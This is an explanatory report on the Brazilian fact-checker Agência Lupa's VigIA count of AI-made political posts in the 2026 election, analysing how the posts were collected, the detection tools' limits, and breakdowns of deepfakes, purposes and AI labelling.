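# Agência Lupa's count of AI-made political posts in Brazil's 2026 election

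## Brazil's 2026 election and the fact-checker that kept the count

Agência Lupa, a Brazilian fact-checking organisation, counted 2,563 political posts made or altered with artificial intelligence during Brazil's 2026 election campaign. Of these, 57% carried no notice that AI had been used. Deepfakes, in which a real person seems to say or do something they did not, rose sharply ahead of the runoff, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil’s Election Flooded With AI Fakes* (27 November 2026).

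### The two votes

Brazil elects its president, Congress and state governors every four years, and in 2026 the electorate numbered about 155 million. A court, the Tribunal Superior Eleitoral (TSE), organises the voting, announces the result and writes the campaign rules. *Brazil’s Ambitious AI Electoral Framework Confronts a Test* (Nicola, 2026) describes its powers as unusually sweeping compared with those of electoral bodies elsewhere. The court had already used them to rule former president Jair Bolsonaro ineligible for office after his attacks on the electoral system. In 2026 his son Flávio Bolsonaro, a senator from the Liberal Party (PL), ran against the sitting president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of the Workers' Party (PT).

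Official campaigning began on 16 August, and the first round of voting was on 4 October. A candidate needed more than half of the valid votes to win the presidency outright. Flávio Bolsonaro finished first with about 47% and Lula second with about 45%, according to Xinhua's *Lula declares victory in Brazil's presidential runoff; Flavio Bolsonaro refuses to concede* (2026), so the two met in a runoff on 25 October. The campaign lasted seven weeks before the first round and three weeks between the rounds, which affects any comparison of the number of posts in each period.

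Lula won the runoff with 51.79% of the valid votes to Flávio Bolsonaro's 48.21%. With every ballot counted, the margin was nearly 4.4 million votes, according to an Associated Press story published by CP24, *Flávio Bolsonaro calls for Brazil’s election results to be ‘annulled’ after loss* (2026). Lula's fourth term starts on 5 January 2027.

Flávio Bolsonaro refused to concede and called for the election to be annulled, mainly because voting hours had been extended. Three minutes before the polls were due to close, Cristiano Zanin, a Supreme Court justice who used to be Lula's lawyer, ordered them to stay open for two more hours. Both campaigns had asked for extra time, Lula's because of trouble with the buses in São Paulo and Salvador, and Flávio Bolsonaro's because of heavy rain in the south. Each candidate tends to do well in the places his campaign cited. The order came so late that staff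 at one polling station in Rio de Janeiro had already switched off the voting machines and could not restart them. Flávio Bolsonaro called the extension unprecedented, the Associated Press reported in The New Indian Express' *Bolsonaro calls for Brazil election results to be 'annulled' after loss* (2026).

The objection had some legal support. *Le elezioni in Brasile sono sempre un laboratorio per la disinformazione* (Capoccia, 2026) cites lawyers who told the BBC that Zanin's order lacked a legal basis. The electoral code voids the vote at a polling station that operates outside the appointed hours, and requires a new election if more than half of the national vote is void. Electoral prosecutors had also opposed the extension, though their opinion reached the TSE after Zanin had ruled. But judges on both courts ruled out annulment. One of them was the TSE's president, Kassio Nunes Marques,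 whom Jair Bolsonaro had appointed to the Supreme Court in 2020. The day after the vote, he said the longer hours had not changed the result, according to MercoPress' *A judge appointed by Jair Bolsonaro rejects his son’s case for annulling* (2026).

The Liberal Party accepted the defeat, but its candidate, Flávio Bolsonaro, did not, and US president Donald Trump called the election rigged. Bolsonaro left for the United States. He later gave up on having the election annulled because allies and lawyers saw legal obstacles, and instead sought to have the court remove Lula and his running mate, according to Correio do Povo's *Flávio Bolsonaro desiste de pedir anulação da eleição e mira cassação* (2026). At the end of October, the two rivals were still involved in 18 lawsuits in the electoral courts, and the fight could last months or even years, according to Veja's *O ‘terceiro turno’ entre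 Lula e Flávio Bolsonaro no TSE* (2026).

Claims of fraud continued to circulate in November. Gilmar Mendes, another Supreme Court justice, dismissed them, citing audits in every state and 179 observers from the Organization of American States, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil Justice Rejects Election Fraud Claims* (2026). On 4 December the TSE unanimously approved the Lula campaign's accounts, which it must do before formally certifying the winners. RedeTV!'s *Julgamento unânime do TSE destrava diplomação de Lula e Alckmin* (2026) gives 10 December as the date of the certification ceremony.

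The online campaign was a major issue in the dispute over the result, although AI was only a minor part of it. In his victory speech, Lula called for stronger digital regulation after what he described as foreign interference through digital platforms.

### Lupa and VigIA

Lupa's ordinary trade is checking what politicians say and what circulates online. In July 2026 it published a report on a decade of electoral disinformation, which O Popular covered. Only 34% of the politicians' statements that checkers had examined over five election cycles were wholly true. The rest contained some exaggeration, omission or falsehood. (Checkers tend to pick statements that look doubtful, so the figure is no measure of how often politicians lie in general.)

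Lupa set up the VigIA project to monitor AI in the 2026 campaign. The name is a pun on *vigia*, Portuguese for a lookout, and IA, the Portuguese abbreviation for AI. Beatriz Farrugia was the researcher responsible for the project's report, and Cristina Tardáguila, who founded Lupa and is now a manager there, spoke publicly about the findings. Bezerra (2026), in *Deepfakes são maioria entre conteúdos de IA publicados antes das eleições*, also names a university partner, the Recod.ai laboratory at the State University of Campinas.

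Recod.ai was already helping newsrooms on the side. In March 2026, journalists at Agence France-Presse asked the laboratory whether a video that supposedly showed a bomb exploding in the Israeli port of Haifa was authentic. The request came through Witness, an organisation that helps people film human rights abuses, according to Pesquisa FAPESP's *IA contra fake news* (2026). VigIA involved asking much the same question about many hundreds of Brazilian campaign posts.

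The reasons for such a project had grown over about a year. ITS Rio, a research institute that studies technology and society, concluded in a guide for journalists that the predicted mass use of deepfakes did not happen in Brazil's 2024 elections, and that authorities and fact-checkers could still verify the ones that did circulate. But in February 2026, Lupa reported that fake content created with AI had grown by 308% from 2024 to 2025, roughly a fourfold rise, according to Agência Brasil's *AI-created fake content in Brazil more than triples from 2024 to 2025* (2026). In April it published a study of AI in 1,294 fact-checks in at least ten languages, described in Ferreira's *AI accelerates misinformation, threatens democracies, survey warns* (2026). Fact-checks cover only what checkers choose to examine, however, and an election offered the chance to search for AI-made posts directly.

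A smaller study came closer to what VigIA would do. Lupa and FAAP, a university in São Paulo, found at least 40 AI-made political videos and images that had gone viral in Brazil between February and June 2026, before official campaigning began. Some were deepfakes, and some gave voters false information about the election. Detection tools, the software that estimates whether AI made a clip, often failed to identify them. This summary comes from OECD's *AI-Generated Political Deepfakes Spread Misinformation Ahead of Brazil's Election* (2026), an AI-written entry in an international database of AI incidents. If the tools miss clips that have already gone viral, a count based only on their results will be unreliable. VigIA had its researchers review those results.

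When the first results came out in September, Tardáguila also stressed that some of the unlabelled posts came from the accounts of candidates and parties, who have a duty to tell voters when they use AI. Crítica reported her remarks in *Levantamento aponta uso de IA sem identificação por candidatos* (2026).

VigIA started its count on 16 August, the first day of official campaigning, and published running totals. On 24 October, the eve of the runoff, its live tracker showed 1,423 AI-made posts, 54% of them without a label, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil Study Finds 1,423 AI Election Posts* (2026). The final total a month later was 80% higher. Several different "Lupa numbers" are therefore in circulation, and most of them are partial counts.

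### Deepfakes, synthetic content and AI labels

A deepfake is an image, video or audio clip made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. A typical Brazilian example from 2026 is a video that falsely shows a celebrity endorsing a candidate. Bezerra lists these among the most frequent cases in VigIA's material, along with clips of journalists who seem to read false news. Fake endorsements were also the most common use of AI in the campaign as a whole and reached millions of views, according to Verificado's *Cómo la inteligencia artificial está influyendo en la desinformación electoral en Brasil* (2026).

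Synthetic content is the broader term. It covers any image, video or audio that someone has made or altered with AI, whether or not it imitates a real person. Capoccia describes AI avatars of political analysts who do not exist, which both camps put into circulation. Such an avatar is synthetic content, but it is not a deepfake, because there is no real analyst whose face or words it counterfeits. It can still mislead people, of course. (Press reports on VigIA sometimes use "synthetic content" more narrowly, for whatever is left once the deepfakes have been taken out.)

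Definitions of deepfake differ on whether the fake must be convincing, which affects how to read the count. The definition above, which matches the wording in Bezerra's article, has no such requirement. A report from the federal government's Secretaria de Políticas Digitais defines deepfakes more narrowly, as a type of synthetic content that mimics reality so well that a person without technical resources cannot tell it is fake. A crude clip of Lula singing an opponent's jingle would meet the first definition but probably not the second.

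An AI label is a notice on a post telling viewers that AI made or altered it, such as a line of text across a campaign video saying that AI generated the images. The TSE's 2024 rules, which the court updated in March 2026, required campaigns to label AI-made material and banned deepfakes that could deceive voters. According to a presentation by TRE-MT, the regional electoral court in the state of Mato Grosso, campaigns must say clearly when they use AI to create content.

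A post can be AI-made without being false. A candidate's team might use AI to draw a backdrop for a slogan, which the rules allow if the post is labelled. Of the 920 posts that VigIA had confirmed as AI-made by 28 September, 45% promoted a candidacy and about a quarter were humour or satire. Another project, the Observatório IA nas Eleições, found a larger share of satire in the months before official campaigning. Balduino (2026) reported in *Flávio e PL lideram uso indevido de IA, diz observatório* that the project examined 413 AI-made political posts from 1 January to 16 August and classed 250 of them, about 60%, as satire meant to ridicule a politician.

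Even calling a post a "deepfake" doesn't establish whether anyone was trying to deceive, because someone can use AI to make a president appear to say something absurd and expect nobody to believe it. Checking for a label doesn't establish this either, since an honest campaign picture breaks the rule if it has no label, and a labeled post can still make a false claim.

Press coverage often blurs the difference between AI use and deception. The Rio Times' November headline describes the election as "flooded" with "AI fakes", and A Crítica's September article switches between AI-made posts and "deceptive content" as if they were the same. VigIA counted AI use, and plenty of deception doesn't need AI. Lupa's July report found that politicians were relying more and more on selective cuts and deliberate omissions, which distort genuine material. The 2,563 posts would include such material only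 if someone had also used AI on it.

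## How posts were collected and confirmed as AI-made

Every post in VigIA's count began as a suspicious post, which someone on the project collected because it might involve AI. The team ran three detection tools on it, and researchers reviewed the results. The posts they judged to be AI-made became confirmed posts. Mistakes can happen at any of these steps, but a gap in collection is more serious than a wrong verdict on a collected post, which changes the total by only one. A gap can leave thousands of posts out of the count, and nobody could tell from the figures.

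### Where the suspicious posts came from

VigIA collected posts from social networks and messaging apps. A Crítica reported that the first batch, from 16 to 26 August, contained 314 suspicious posts, of which VigIA confirmed 282. The newspaper also reported that 202 posts came from Facebook and 62 from Instagram. It describes these as deceptive, so they are probably among the 282 confirmed posts, which would leave 18 from all other sources, including the messaging apps.

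That is an odd result for Brazil, where almost everyone uses WhatsApp and political rumours have long spread on it. The most likely explanation is that researchers can search public posts on Facebook and Instagram but not WhatsApp messages, which are encrypted. On WhatsApp, they see only what circulates in groups they have joined and what people forward to them. The 18 posts are therefore not evidence that AI-made material was rare on messaging apps.

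Neither A Crítica nor Bezerra explains how VigIA chose which posts to collect. Leal's (2025) slide presentation, *Enfrentando deepfakes*, described LupaScan, Lupa's own software for monitoring social platforms, but neither article connects it with VigIA. The collection method affects the percentages as well as the total. Checking a list of candidates' accounts will find many posts from official accounts, searching for captions such as "made with AI" will find many labelled posts, and relying on readers' tips will mostly find posts that have already spread or that look fake. VigIA may have used all three methods.

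Whatever the method, a post enters the collection only if somebody suspects AI, so VigIA was most likely to miss the most convincing fakes. A video of Lula singing his opponent's jingle is easily included, but a genuine interview with one sentence in a cloned voice may never be, because viewers have no reason to suspect it.

The count may also miss standalone audio. Bezerra describes the posts that VigIA analysed as images and videos. If that description is exact, the count would exclude voice messages made with cloned voices, which are easy to make and forward.

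### How detection tools work and why they fail

A detection tool gives a file a score, for example 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1. The user picks a cut-off above which a file counts as AI-made. A lower cut-off catches more AI-made files but also flags more genuine ones.

Most of these tools are neural networks. Developers train them on large numbers of genuine and AI-made examples, adjusting the network until its scores separate the two groups. The network relies on statistical traces that people can't see. For example, a camera's sensor leaves fine-grained noise across a photograph, while an image generator, which has no sensor, tends to leave faint regular patterns because of the way it builds up pixels. Tools for video may also measure flicker between frames, blurring around the edge of a swapped face, or a mismatch between lips and sound. Voice-cloning software can leave similar traces in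 the frequencies of speech.

Social media posts are hard material for such tools, for several reasons:

- **Compression.** Platforms shrink images and videos by throwing away fine detail that viewers hardly notice. Many of the traces are in that detail. When someone downloads a clip and uploads it again, the platform compresses it again, and after several rounds a genuine clip and a fake one can look much the same to a detector.
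- **Re-recording.** If someone plays a deepfake on a laptop and films the screen with a phone, the new file really does come from a camera. It carries the phone's sensor noise on top of whatever remains of the generator's patterns.
- **Partial edits.** Suppose a cloned voice replaces four seconds of a genuine 60-second speech. A tool that averages its score over the whole clip is then scoring material that is 93% genuine, even if those four seconds reverse the speaker's meaning.

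Detection tools also go out of date. A network trained on last year's generators may miss posts from a new generator that leaves different traces. Tools also sometimes flag genuine clips, because the filters, sharpening and noise removal common in campaign videos can alter a clip enough to make it look AI-made.

Lupa had seen detection tools fail in this way before the campaign began, in its study with FAAP of at least 40 viral AI-made posts. The OECD entry on that study gives no results for individual tools. Viral posts are probably a severe test, since they have usually been uploaded many times. The sample can be used to estimate how often tools miss fakes, but it is small, and it includes no genuine posts to test for false flags.

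### Three tools and a human review

VigIA ran its three tools with Recod.ai. In Recod.ai's careful analysis of the Haifa video, doctoral student Mateus de Padua Vicente used several tools and wrote a report that picked out individual frames. He concluded that the video was probably fake, according to Pesquisa FAPESP (2026). Recod.ai analysed about 20 videos with Witness in 2025 and about ten in early 2026.

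VigIA had to work much faster, analysing 972 posts between 16 August and 28 September, or about 22 a day. Few of them can have been checked as closely as the Haifa video, though many presumably needed less checking.

Bezerra doesn't name the three tools or say what the researchers did when the tools disagreed. The rule for handling disagreements can make a large difference. Suppose three hypothetical tools each catch 70% of AI-made posts, wrongly flag 10% of genuine ones, and make their mistakes independently. If one positive result is enough, only 2.7% of AI-made posts are missed (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3), while stricter rules miss far more.

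| Rule (invented error rates) | AI-made posts caught | Genuine posts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One positive result is enough | 97.3% | 27.1% |
| At least two tools must agree | 78.4% | 2.8% |
| All three tools must agree | 34.3% | 0.1% |

Combining real tools would help less because developers often train them on similar material, so when one tool gets a clip wrong, the others are more likely to get it wrong too.

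The researchers' review could make up for some of this. A fact-checker can look for the original video or find out that the candidate was in another city that day, and neither check depends on traces in the pixels. But a score alone gives a reviewer little to check. *Na eleição, a corrida também é para detectar o uso de IA* (Rossini, 2026) describes researchers developing models that explain the signs of fabrication, which would let a reviewer look at the suspect part of an image and judge it.

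People also make mistakes, especially with sound. *Disassembling the Machine*, Coding Rights' guide to online political debate in 2026, cites a University College London study in which listeners failed to detect cloned voices 27% of the time. A trained fact-checker with time to look for the original recording should do better than someone judging by ear alone, but how much better is unknown.

After confirming that a post was AI-made, the researchers recorded whether it was a deepfake or other synthetic content, whether it had an AI label, what kind of account had published it, which politicians it showed and what it was for. Deciding on a purpose takes more judgement than checking for a label, because a clip that ridicules Lula can be both a joke and an attack. In Bezerra's figures, the shares for promotion, attack and humour add up to roughly 95%, which suggests that VigIA gave each post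 a single main purpose.

### How many posts passed each stage

The 282 confirmed posts in the August batch were 90% of the 314 that VigIA had collected. By 28 September it had collected 1,941 suspicious posts and analysed 972 of them, as Bezerra reported, and it had confirmed 920 of those, or 95%. (Bezerra's article also refers to the 920 as the posts "analysed", so the two figures are easy to mix up.)

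The confirmation rate seems to have risen. If VigIA had finished analysing the August batch when it published those results, it rejected 32 of the first 314 posts but only 20 of the next 658, which would put the confirmation rate for the later posts at 97%. The collectors may have become better at spotting AI, or the team may have analysed the obvious cases first. Reviewers who had seen hundreds of AI-made posts may also have become too ready to confirm new ones.

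VigIA's 95% confirmation rate seems high given that detection tools often fail. Labels partly explain it, since 371 of the 920 confirmed posts carried one disclosing the use of AI. Without those 371, and assuming that none of the 52 rejected posts had a label, VigIA still confirmed 549 of 601 posts, or 91%. If the tools missed as many posts as the Lupa and FAAP study suggests, then either one positive result was enough to confirm a post or the human reviewers overruled the software fairly often.

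On 28 September, Lupa had yet to analyse 969 suspicious posts, almost exactly half of the collection. This backlog isn't surprising for an organisation of its size. Leal, its executive director, said it had more than 30 staff in 2025, and they also had to fact-check the rest of the campaign.

The count stood at 1,423 on 24 October and ended at 2,563, the total that The Rio Times reported in November. Even if VigIA had confirmed all 969 posts in the September backlog, the total would have reached only 1,889, so at least 674 of the final posts entered the collection after 28 September. At the September confirmation rate, the team would have had to analyse about 2,700 posts to reach the full count.

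VigIA added 1,140 confirmed posts after 24 October, when only a week of the study period remained. Many of them had probably been waiting in the queue, so the running totals are a poor guide to when people published the posts.

### What detection errors do to the total

False alarms matter less here because VigIA had already selected posts that looked AI-made, so probably few of them were genuine. As an example with invented figures, suppose that 935 of the 972 analysed posts were AI-made, and that VigIA's tools and reviewers together catch 97.3% of AI-made posts and wrongly confirm 27.1% of genuine ones. They would then confirm 910 AI-made posts and 10 genuine ones, for a total of 920, the number VigIA reported.

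Now apply the same procedure to 972 political posts picked at random, of which 5% are AI-made (another invented figure).

| Invented example | VigIA's 972 selected posts | 972 random political posts |
|---|---|---|
| AI-made posts | 935 | 49 |
| Genuine posts | 37 | 923 |
| AI-made posts confirmed | 910 | 48 |
| Genuine posts wrongly confirmed | 10 | 250 |
| Share of confirmed posts that are wrong | 1% | 84% |

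The procedure is equally accurate in both columns, but the random sample contains 923 genuine posts that it could mislabel as AI-made, compared with 37 in the selected sample. The errors in the selected sample also nearly cancel out, because the procedure misses 25 AI-made posts and wrongly counts 10 genuine ones, which makes its total of 920 only 15 too low.

The example assumes that nearly all of the selected posts were AI-made. The main evidence for that is VigIA's own confirmation rate, but a careless procedure would also produce a high rate. If reviewers confirmed 97% of AI-made posts and 90% of genuine ones, a pool of 646 AI-made posts and 326 genuine ones would also give 920 confirmations, about 293 of them wrong.

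The real error rate is very unlikely to be that bad, because the labelled posts are almost certainly AI-made and the reviewers rejected some posts in both periods. But the confirmation rate doesn't show how often the reviewers were right. A better test would be to mix posts of known origin into the queue, without telling the reviewers, and count how many genuine ones they confirm as AI-made.

VigIA had rejected 52 posts by 28 September. Even if all of them were AI-made, the count at that date would have been 972 instead of 920, less than 6% higher.

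### Posts that VigIA never collected

The number of AI-made political posts outside VigIA's collection has no known upper limit. The 2,563 posts it found would be about half of those Brazilians published during the campaign if there were 5,000, but only about one in twenty if there were 50,000. VigIA's total and the percentages calculated from it would be the same in either case.

This makes some of the coverage hard to justify. Agência Brasil's *Mesmo proibidos, deepfakes tomam conta das redes antes da eleição* (2026) claims that deepfakes were taking over social networks before the election, based on the 920 posts confirmed by 28 September. Those posts show that deepfakes were common among the AI-made material VigIA found, but they can't show that deepfakes were taking over the networks, because VigIA didn't count all political posts.

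Researchers could estimate how many AI-made posts VigIA missed by having a second team collect posts independently and comparing the two lists. Biologists count fish in a similar way, by marking and releasing one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. In another invented example, if the second team found 500 AI-made posts and 100 of them were already among VigIA's 2,563, then VigIA would have found about a fifth of all such posts, for an estimated total of roughly 12,800. That estimate would probably be too low, because both teams would tend to find the same public, widely shared posts and miss the same private messages.

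## What the posts showed and what they were for

Lupa classed nearly 45% of the 2,563 posts in its final count, or about 1,150, as deepfakes. The remaining 1,400 or so were other synthetic content, which can range from an AI-generated campaign picture to an invented voter speaking.

The best figures that give more detail than that split are older. Bezerra gives figures on purposes and people for the 920 posts that VigIA had confirmed by 28 September, and the platform figures in A Crítica cover only the first 11 days of the campaign.

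| Breakdown | Confirmed posts at that date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Type, final count (November) | 2,563 | Nearly 45% deepfakes, just over 55% other synthetic content |
| Type, to 28 September | 920 | 554 deepfakes (60%), 366 other synthetic content (40%) |
| Purpose, to 28 September | 920 | 414 promotion (45%), about a quarter attack, about a quarter humour or satire |
| People shown, to 28 September | 920 | Lula 379 (41%), Flávio Bolsonaro 190 (21%) |
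| Platform, to 26 August | 282 | Facebook 202 (72%), Instagram 62 (22%) |

The final count is almost three times the size of the September one, so the September proportions may not have held. The deepfake share clearly changed, but the shares of posts showing particular people look more stable. On 26 August, Lula appeared in 115 of 282 posts (41%) and Flávio Bolsonaro in 56 (20%), almost the same shares as a month later.

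The platform figures deserve the least trust. Facebook's 72% probably reflects where VigIA was looking more than where the AI-made posts were. The figures leave almost no share for TikTok, which had a genre of AI-made campaign videos by then. *Eleitores gerados por IA fazem campanha no TikTok* (Bortolon, 2026), an investigation for the fact-checker Aos Fatos, described AI-made voters who tell the camera how they will vote for president. It was published on 24 August, in the middle of VigIA's first batch.

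The material consisted of images and videos, which Bezerra's figures combine. Separating them would be useful because a still image can show a politician somewhere he never went but can't fake his voice.

Most of the posts were about the presidential race. Even so, at least 351 of the 920 showed neither Lula, who appeared in 379, nor Flávio Bolsonaro, who appeared in 190. The number is higher if some posts showed both men. These would include posts about other candidates and posts about the presidential race that showed only an invented person.

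### Promotion, attack and humour

The most common purpose was to promote somebody. By late September, people were using AI to praise a candidate almost twice as often as to attack one in the posts VigIA covered. This is very different from the usual picture of an election deepfake, such as a fake confession released two days before the vote.

The three purposes describe a post's method and are a poor guide to who benefits from it. If an AI-made pensioner blames Lula for the price of food, the post is an attack, but it may help Flávio Bolsonaro as much as an advert that names him. Humour is even harder to interpret, because a clip that makes a candidate look ridiculous could come from an opponent or from a teenager with no interest in the result.

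The split is clearer for the two main candidates. Bezerra gives the two most common purposes for each man. If each post has a single main purpose, as the overall figures suggest, the other purposes can account for no more than the remaining posts.

| To 28 September | Posts showing Lula (379) | Posts showing Flávio Bolsonaro (190) |
|---|---|---|
| Humour or satire | 39% (about 148) | 28% (about 53) |
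| Attacks on his candidacy | 34% (about 129) | At most 32% (about 61) |
| Promotion of his candidacy | At most 27% (about 102) | 40% (about 76) |

Most posts showing Lula mocked or attacked him. He appeared in about 129 attack posts, more than half of all those VigIA had confirmed by then. Among posts showing Flávio Bolsonaro, the largest group supported him.

This makes some of the press's wording look wrong. A Crítica called Lula the biggest "victim" of false AI content and Flávio Bolsonaro the second biggest. Caniato (2026), in *A enxurrada de deepfakes de Lula e Flávio Bolsonaro no primeiro turno*, called both men the main targets of the fakes. These labels roughly fit Lula, though some of the jokes may have been affectionate. But about 76 of the 190 posts that showed Flávio Bolsonaro were meant to help elect him, so the labels don't fit him.

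The published percentages also don't show whether Flávio Bolsonaro or Lula got more AI-made promotion. A larger share of the posts showing Flávio were promotional, but fewer posts showed him. If every unexplained post showing Lula was promotional, Lula had about 102 promotional posts to Flávio's 76. If few of them were, Lula had far fewer.

Lula appeared twice as often as his opponent. He was the sitting president, with a record to attack and a face Brazilians recognise, and either reason would probably be enough to explain the difference. The difference also doesn't depend much on the date of the figures.

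Excluding jokes, at most 102 of the promotional posts could have shown Lula and at most 137 could have shown Flávio Bolsonaro. That leaves at least about 175 of the 414 promotional posts that showed neither man. Many of these were presumably for people running for governor, Congress or a state assembly. A little-known candidate who can't pay a film crew has more use for a cheap video generator than a presidential campaign does.

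### Real people with invented words

The fake newsreaders and fake celebrity endorsements in VigIA's material are deepfakes whether or not what they say is true. A clip of an AI-made copy of a news presenter reading out an accurate poll would still be a deepfake, and so would a video endorsement from a singer who supports the candidate but never recorded it.

Fake newscasts were already circulating in 2022, when Brazil's first widely documented electoral deepfake imitated *Jornal Nacional*, TV Globo's evening news. Its makers manipulated the voice, matched the lip movements to it and copied the programme's visual style. The method relies on viewers' trust in the programme. Someone who believes no politician may still believe the newsreader, and much of the persuasive effect comes from the studio and graphics, before anyone speaks.

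Fake endorsements work similarly, but rely on a famous person's popularity instead of a newsroom's authority. Verificado found them for both candidates. la diaria's *IA, religión y apuestas* (2026) also describes AI as a way to fabricate scenes, endorsements and statements.

The best-documented case of a famous face put to work for a candidate is an odd one, because the famous man was the candidate's father. Flávio Bolsonaro's party convention featured AI-generated images of Jair Bolsonaro, who was in custody at the time, according to AP (2026). Nobody needed AI to learn that the former president backed his own son. But if the images showed him doing something he had not done, they were deepfakes under VigIA's definition, which has no exception for a willing subject or for a message he would agree with. (The convention came before official campaigning, so it falls outside the count unless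 somebody posted the images again after 16 August. The case mattered more in court, where it led the TSE to set new standards for deepfakes.)

Lula's party, the PT, took its own complaint about deepfakes to the electoral court that summer. It accused Flávio Bolsonaro and other politicians of amplifying deepfake videos of Lula through Instagram profiles, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Used in Political Attack Against Lula in Brazil* (2026). This is another machine-written entry in the OECD's incident database, and it records one side's accusation. It also mentions AI-created jingles. A jingle that AI has composed and sung in a made-up voice is synthetic content, but it becomes a deepfake if the voice is a copy of Lula's.

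### Invented supporters

Dona Maria, the most famous AI-made person in the election, is a fictional elderly Black woman who complains angrily about Lula, on subjects such as food prices and Donald Trump's tariffs. Dias (2026) reported in *Brazil's 2026 Elections Are Its First Real Stress Test for AI Regulation* that Daniel Cristiano dos Santos, a 37-year-old Uber driver from the countryside of Rio de Janeiro, creates her with Google's Gemini and Flow for about $4 a video. Judging by the reactions to one popular video, most viewers seemed to think she was real.

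The choice of character helps make the posts persuasive. Dias points out that Dona Maria belongs to a group that overwhelmingly supports Lula, so her complaints sound like those of a voter he has lost. The researcher Rafaela Ferreira argued in *How Pro-Bolsonaro Deep Fakes Have Fueled Disinformation Amid Brazil's Elections* (Panamerican Dispatch, 2026) that Dona Maria's age also helps, because people tend to treat older women as wise.

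Santos denied that he had created Dona Maria for electoral purposes. He had other possible motives: he earned about $200 a month from Instagram, and he told the BBC that the algorithm rewards subjects that make people angry. He also sold a $20 course on making such videos. In one lesson he creates another elderly character, puts her in a Brazil shirt at a typical pro-Bolsonaro rally, and offers students the prompt. Anyone sorting posts by purpose has to rely on their content rather than their maker's intent, and in the videos Dona Maria attacks a candidate.

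Large pro-Lula pages copied Dona Maria. Their version says she believed in Bolsonaro, "was deceived", and now defends Lula. Although the copy attributes new views to an existing character, neither it nor the original is a deepfake under VigIA's definition, because neither imitates a real person.

The 2,563 posts probably include few Dona Maria videos, though the number is unknown, because TikTok and Instagram had deleted her main accounts before the campaign began. Days before the runoff, Panamerican Dispatch found two small TikTok accounts still reposting her videos.

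Several videos flatter Flávio Bolsonaro by showing a different invented woman, in a blue and white skirt, dancing beside him at his rallies. Panamerican Dispatch calls the videos deepfakes. Under VigIA's definition, they are deepfakes of Bolsonaro if the AI changed what he did, for example by making him turn and dance with her. If it only added her to genuine rally footage, they are better described as synthetic content.

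The third case dates from the runoff campaign. On 13 October Eduarda Campopiano, who had just won a seat in a state assembly, posted an AI-made image of a Black woman cleaning a street in São Paulo. Workers' Party supporters had held a large protest on Avenida Paulista three days earlier, and Campopiano asked who cleans up after people who claim to defend the workers. The protest and the graffiti that supporters left behind were real, but the cleaner was invented. Panamerican Dispatch calls this image a deepfake too, although it doesn't show a real person doing something they didn't do.

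The electoral rules draw the line in a different place. A presentation by MPF, the federal prosecution service, summarises the TSE's ban as covering AI that creates, replaces or alters the image or voice of a living, dead or fictitious person in order to harm or favour a candidacy. "Fictitious" seems to cover Dona Maria, the dancer and the street cleaner, but the lawyers and researchers Dias spoke to in May did not all agree. The electoral lawyer Fernando Neisser thought Dona Maria was plainly illegal, while Paulo Rená da Silva Santarém, of the internet research institute IRIS, asked whether she was a deepfake.

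So VigIA's deepfake figure is not a count of banned posts. Some of the roughly 1,400 posts it classed as other synthetic content may be deepfakes under the court's definition, and the published figures don't show how many contain invented people.

### How many were "AI fakes"?

The Rio Times used the phrase "AI fakes" in its November headline and "AI-made political posts" in the summary below it. The summary is accurate, but whether the headline is accurate depends on how "fake" is defined.

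If "fake" means a counterfeit of a real person, the phrase fits a little under half of the posts in the final count. Caniato's headline is also too broad. It announces a flood of deepfakes based on more than 900 AI-edited posts, but VigIA had classed 554 of its 920 posts as deepfakes at the time.

Most readers probably take "fake" to mean something that could fool them, and the figures give only a range for how many posts fit that description. Of the 920 September posts, 554 were deepfakes and about 230 were humour or satire. The number of deepfakes that were not jokes therefore lies between 324 (35% of the posts), if all the humorous posts were deepfakes, and 554 (60%), if none were. Assuming that humour still made up a quarter of the final count of 2,563 posts, the same calculation gives 20% to 45%, or roughly 500 to 1,150 posts.

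That range still doesn't measure how many posts were deceptive. It leaves out invented voters like Dona Maria, who fooled many people without imitating anyone. It includes deepfakes too crude to fool anyone and any that were clearly labeled as AI. A satirical clip can also lose its caption the first time someone forwards it, and may then deceive people as well as any other fake.

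## Who posted them and which posts carried an AI label

In the final count, 57% of the 2,563 posts (about 1,460) carried no AI label, The Rio Times reported in November. The other 1,100 or so carried some form of AI disclosure. The best figures on who published the posts are older and cover the 920 that VigIA had confirmed by 28 September.

According to Bezerra, ordinary users published 47% of those 920 posts (about 432), unknown profiles published 27% (about 248), and official campaign accounts published 24.5% (about 225). That leaves about 14 posts from other kinds of accounts.

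Candidates and parties run a tiny fraction of Brazil's social media accounts, so nearly a quarter of the posts counted is a large share. It is that high partly because the researchers could see candidates' public accounts but not most WhatsApp groups. Official accounts almost certainly posted a smaller share of all AI-made political posts in Brazil. But VigIA counts a post by a presidential candidate with millions of followers the same as one by a user with fifty, so official accounts may have had more than a quarter of the audience.

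### Official accounts compared with everyone else

Of the 920 posts, 549 had no AI label, and candidates or parties published 75 of those. Bezerra also reports that candidates or parties published 29 of the 554 deepfakes.

| To 28 September | Official accounts | Everyone else | All confirmed posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | About 225 | About 695 | 920 |
| With an AI label | About 150 (67%) | About 221 (32%) | 371 (40%) |
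| Without an AI label | 75 (33%) | 474 (68%) | 549 (60%) |
| Deepfakes | 29 (13%) | 525 (76%) | 554 (60%) |

Official accounts left about a third of their AI-made posts unlabelled, and everyone else left about two-thirds. The gap for deepfakes is much wider.

The comparison only works if "official accounts" means the same thing in every row, and the wording varies. The 24.5% refers to accounts of candidacies, while the 75 and the 29 refer to candidates or parties. If VigIA put party accounts in a separate group, their posts are probably among the 14 left over. Adding all 14 to the official column would barely change the result, lowering that column's unlabelled share from 33% to 31% and raising everyone else's from 68% to 70%.

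Bezerra attributes 525 deepfakes to ordinary users, but in the overall split ordinary users published only about 432 posts of any kind. The 525 must therefore include deepfakes from unknown profiles, and Bezerra says the group includes anonymous accounts. At least 93 of the 525 came from accounts that the overall split doesn't class as ordinary users, so the figures don't show that ordinary voters published 95% of the deepfakes.

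Official accounts may have labelled more of their posts partly because they published fewer deepfakes. A campaign has no reason to hide that it used AI to draw a sunrise behind its slogan, but someone who fakes a newscast has a reason to avoid a label that would reveal the deception.

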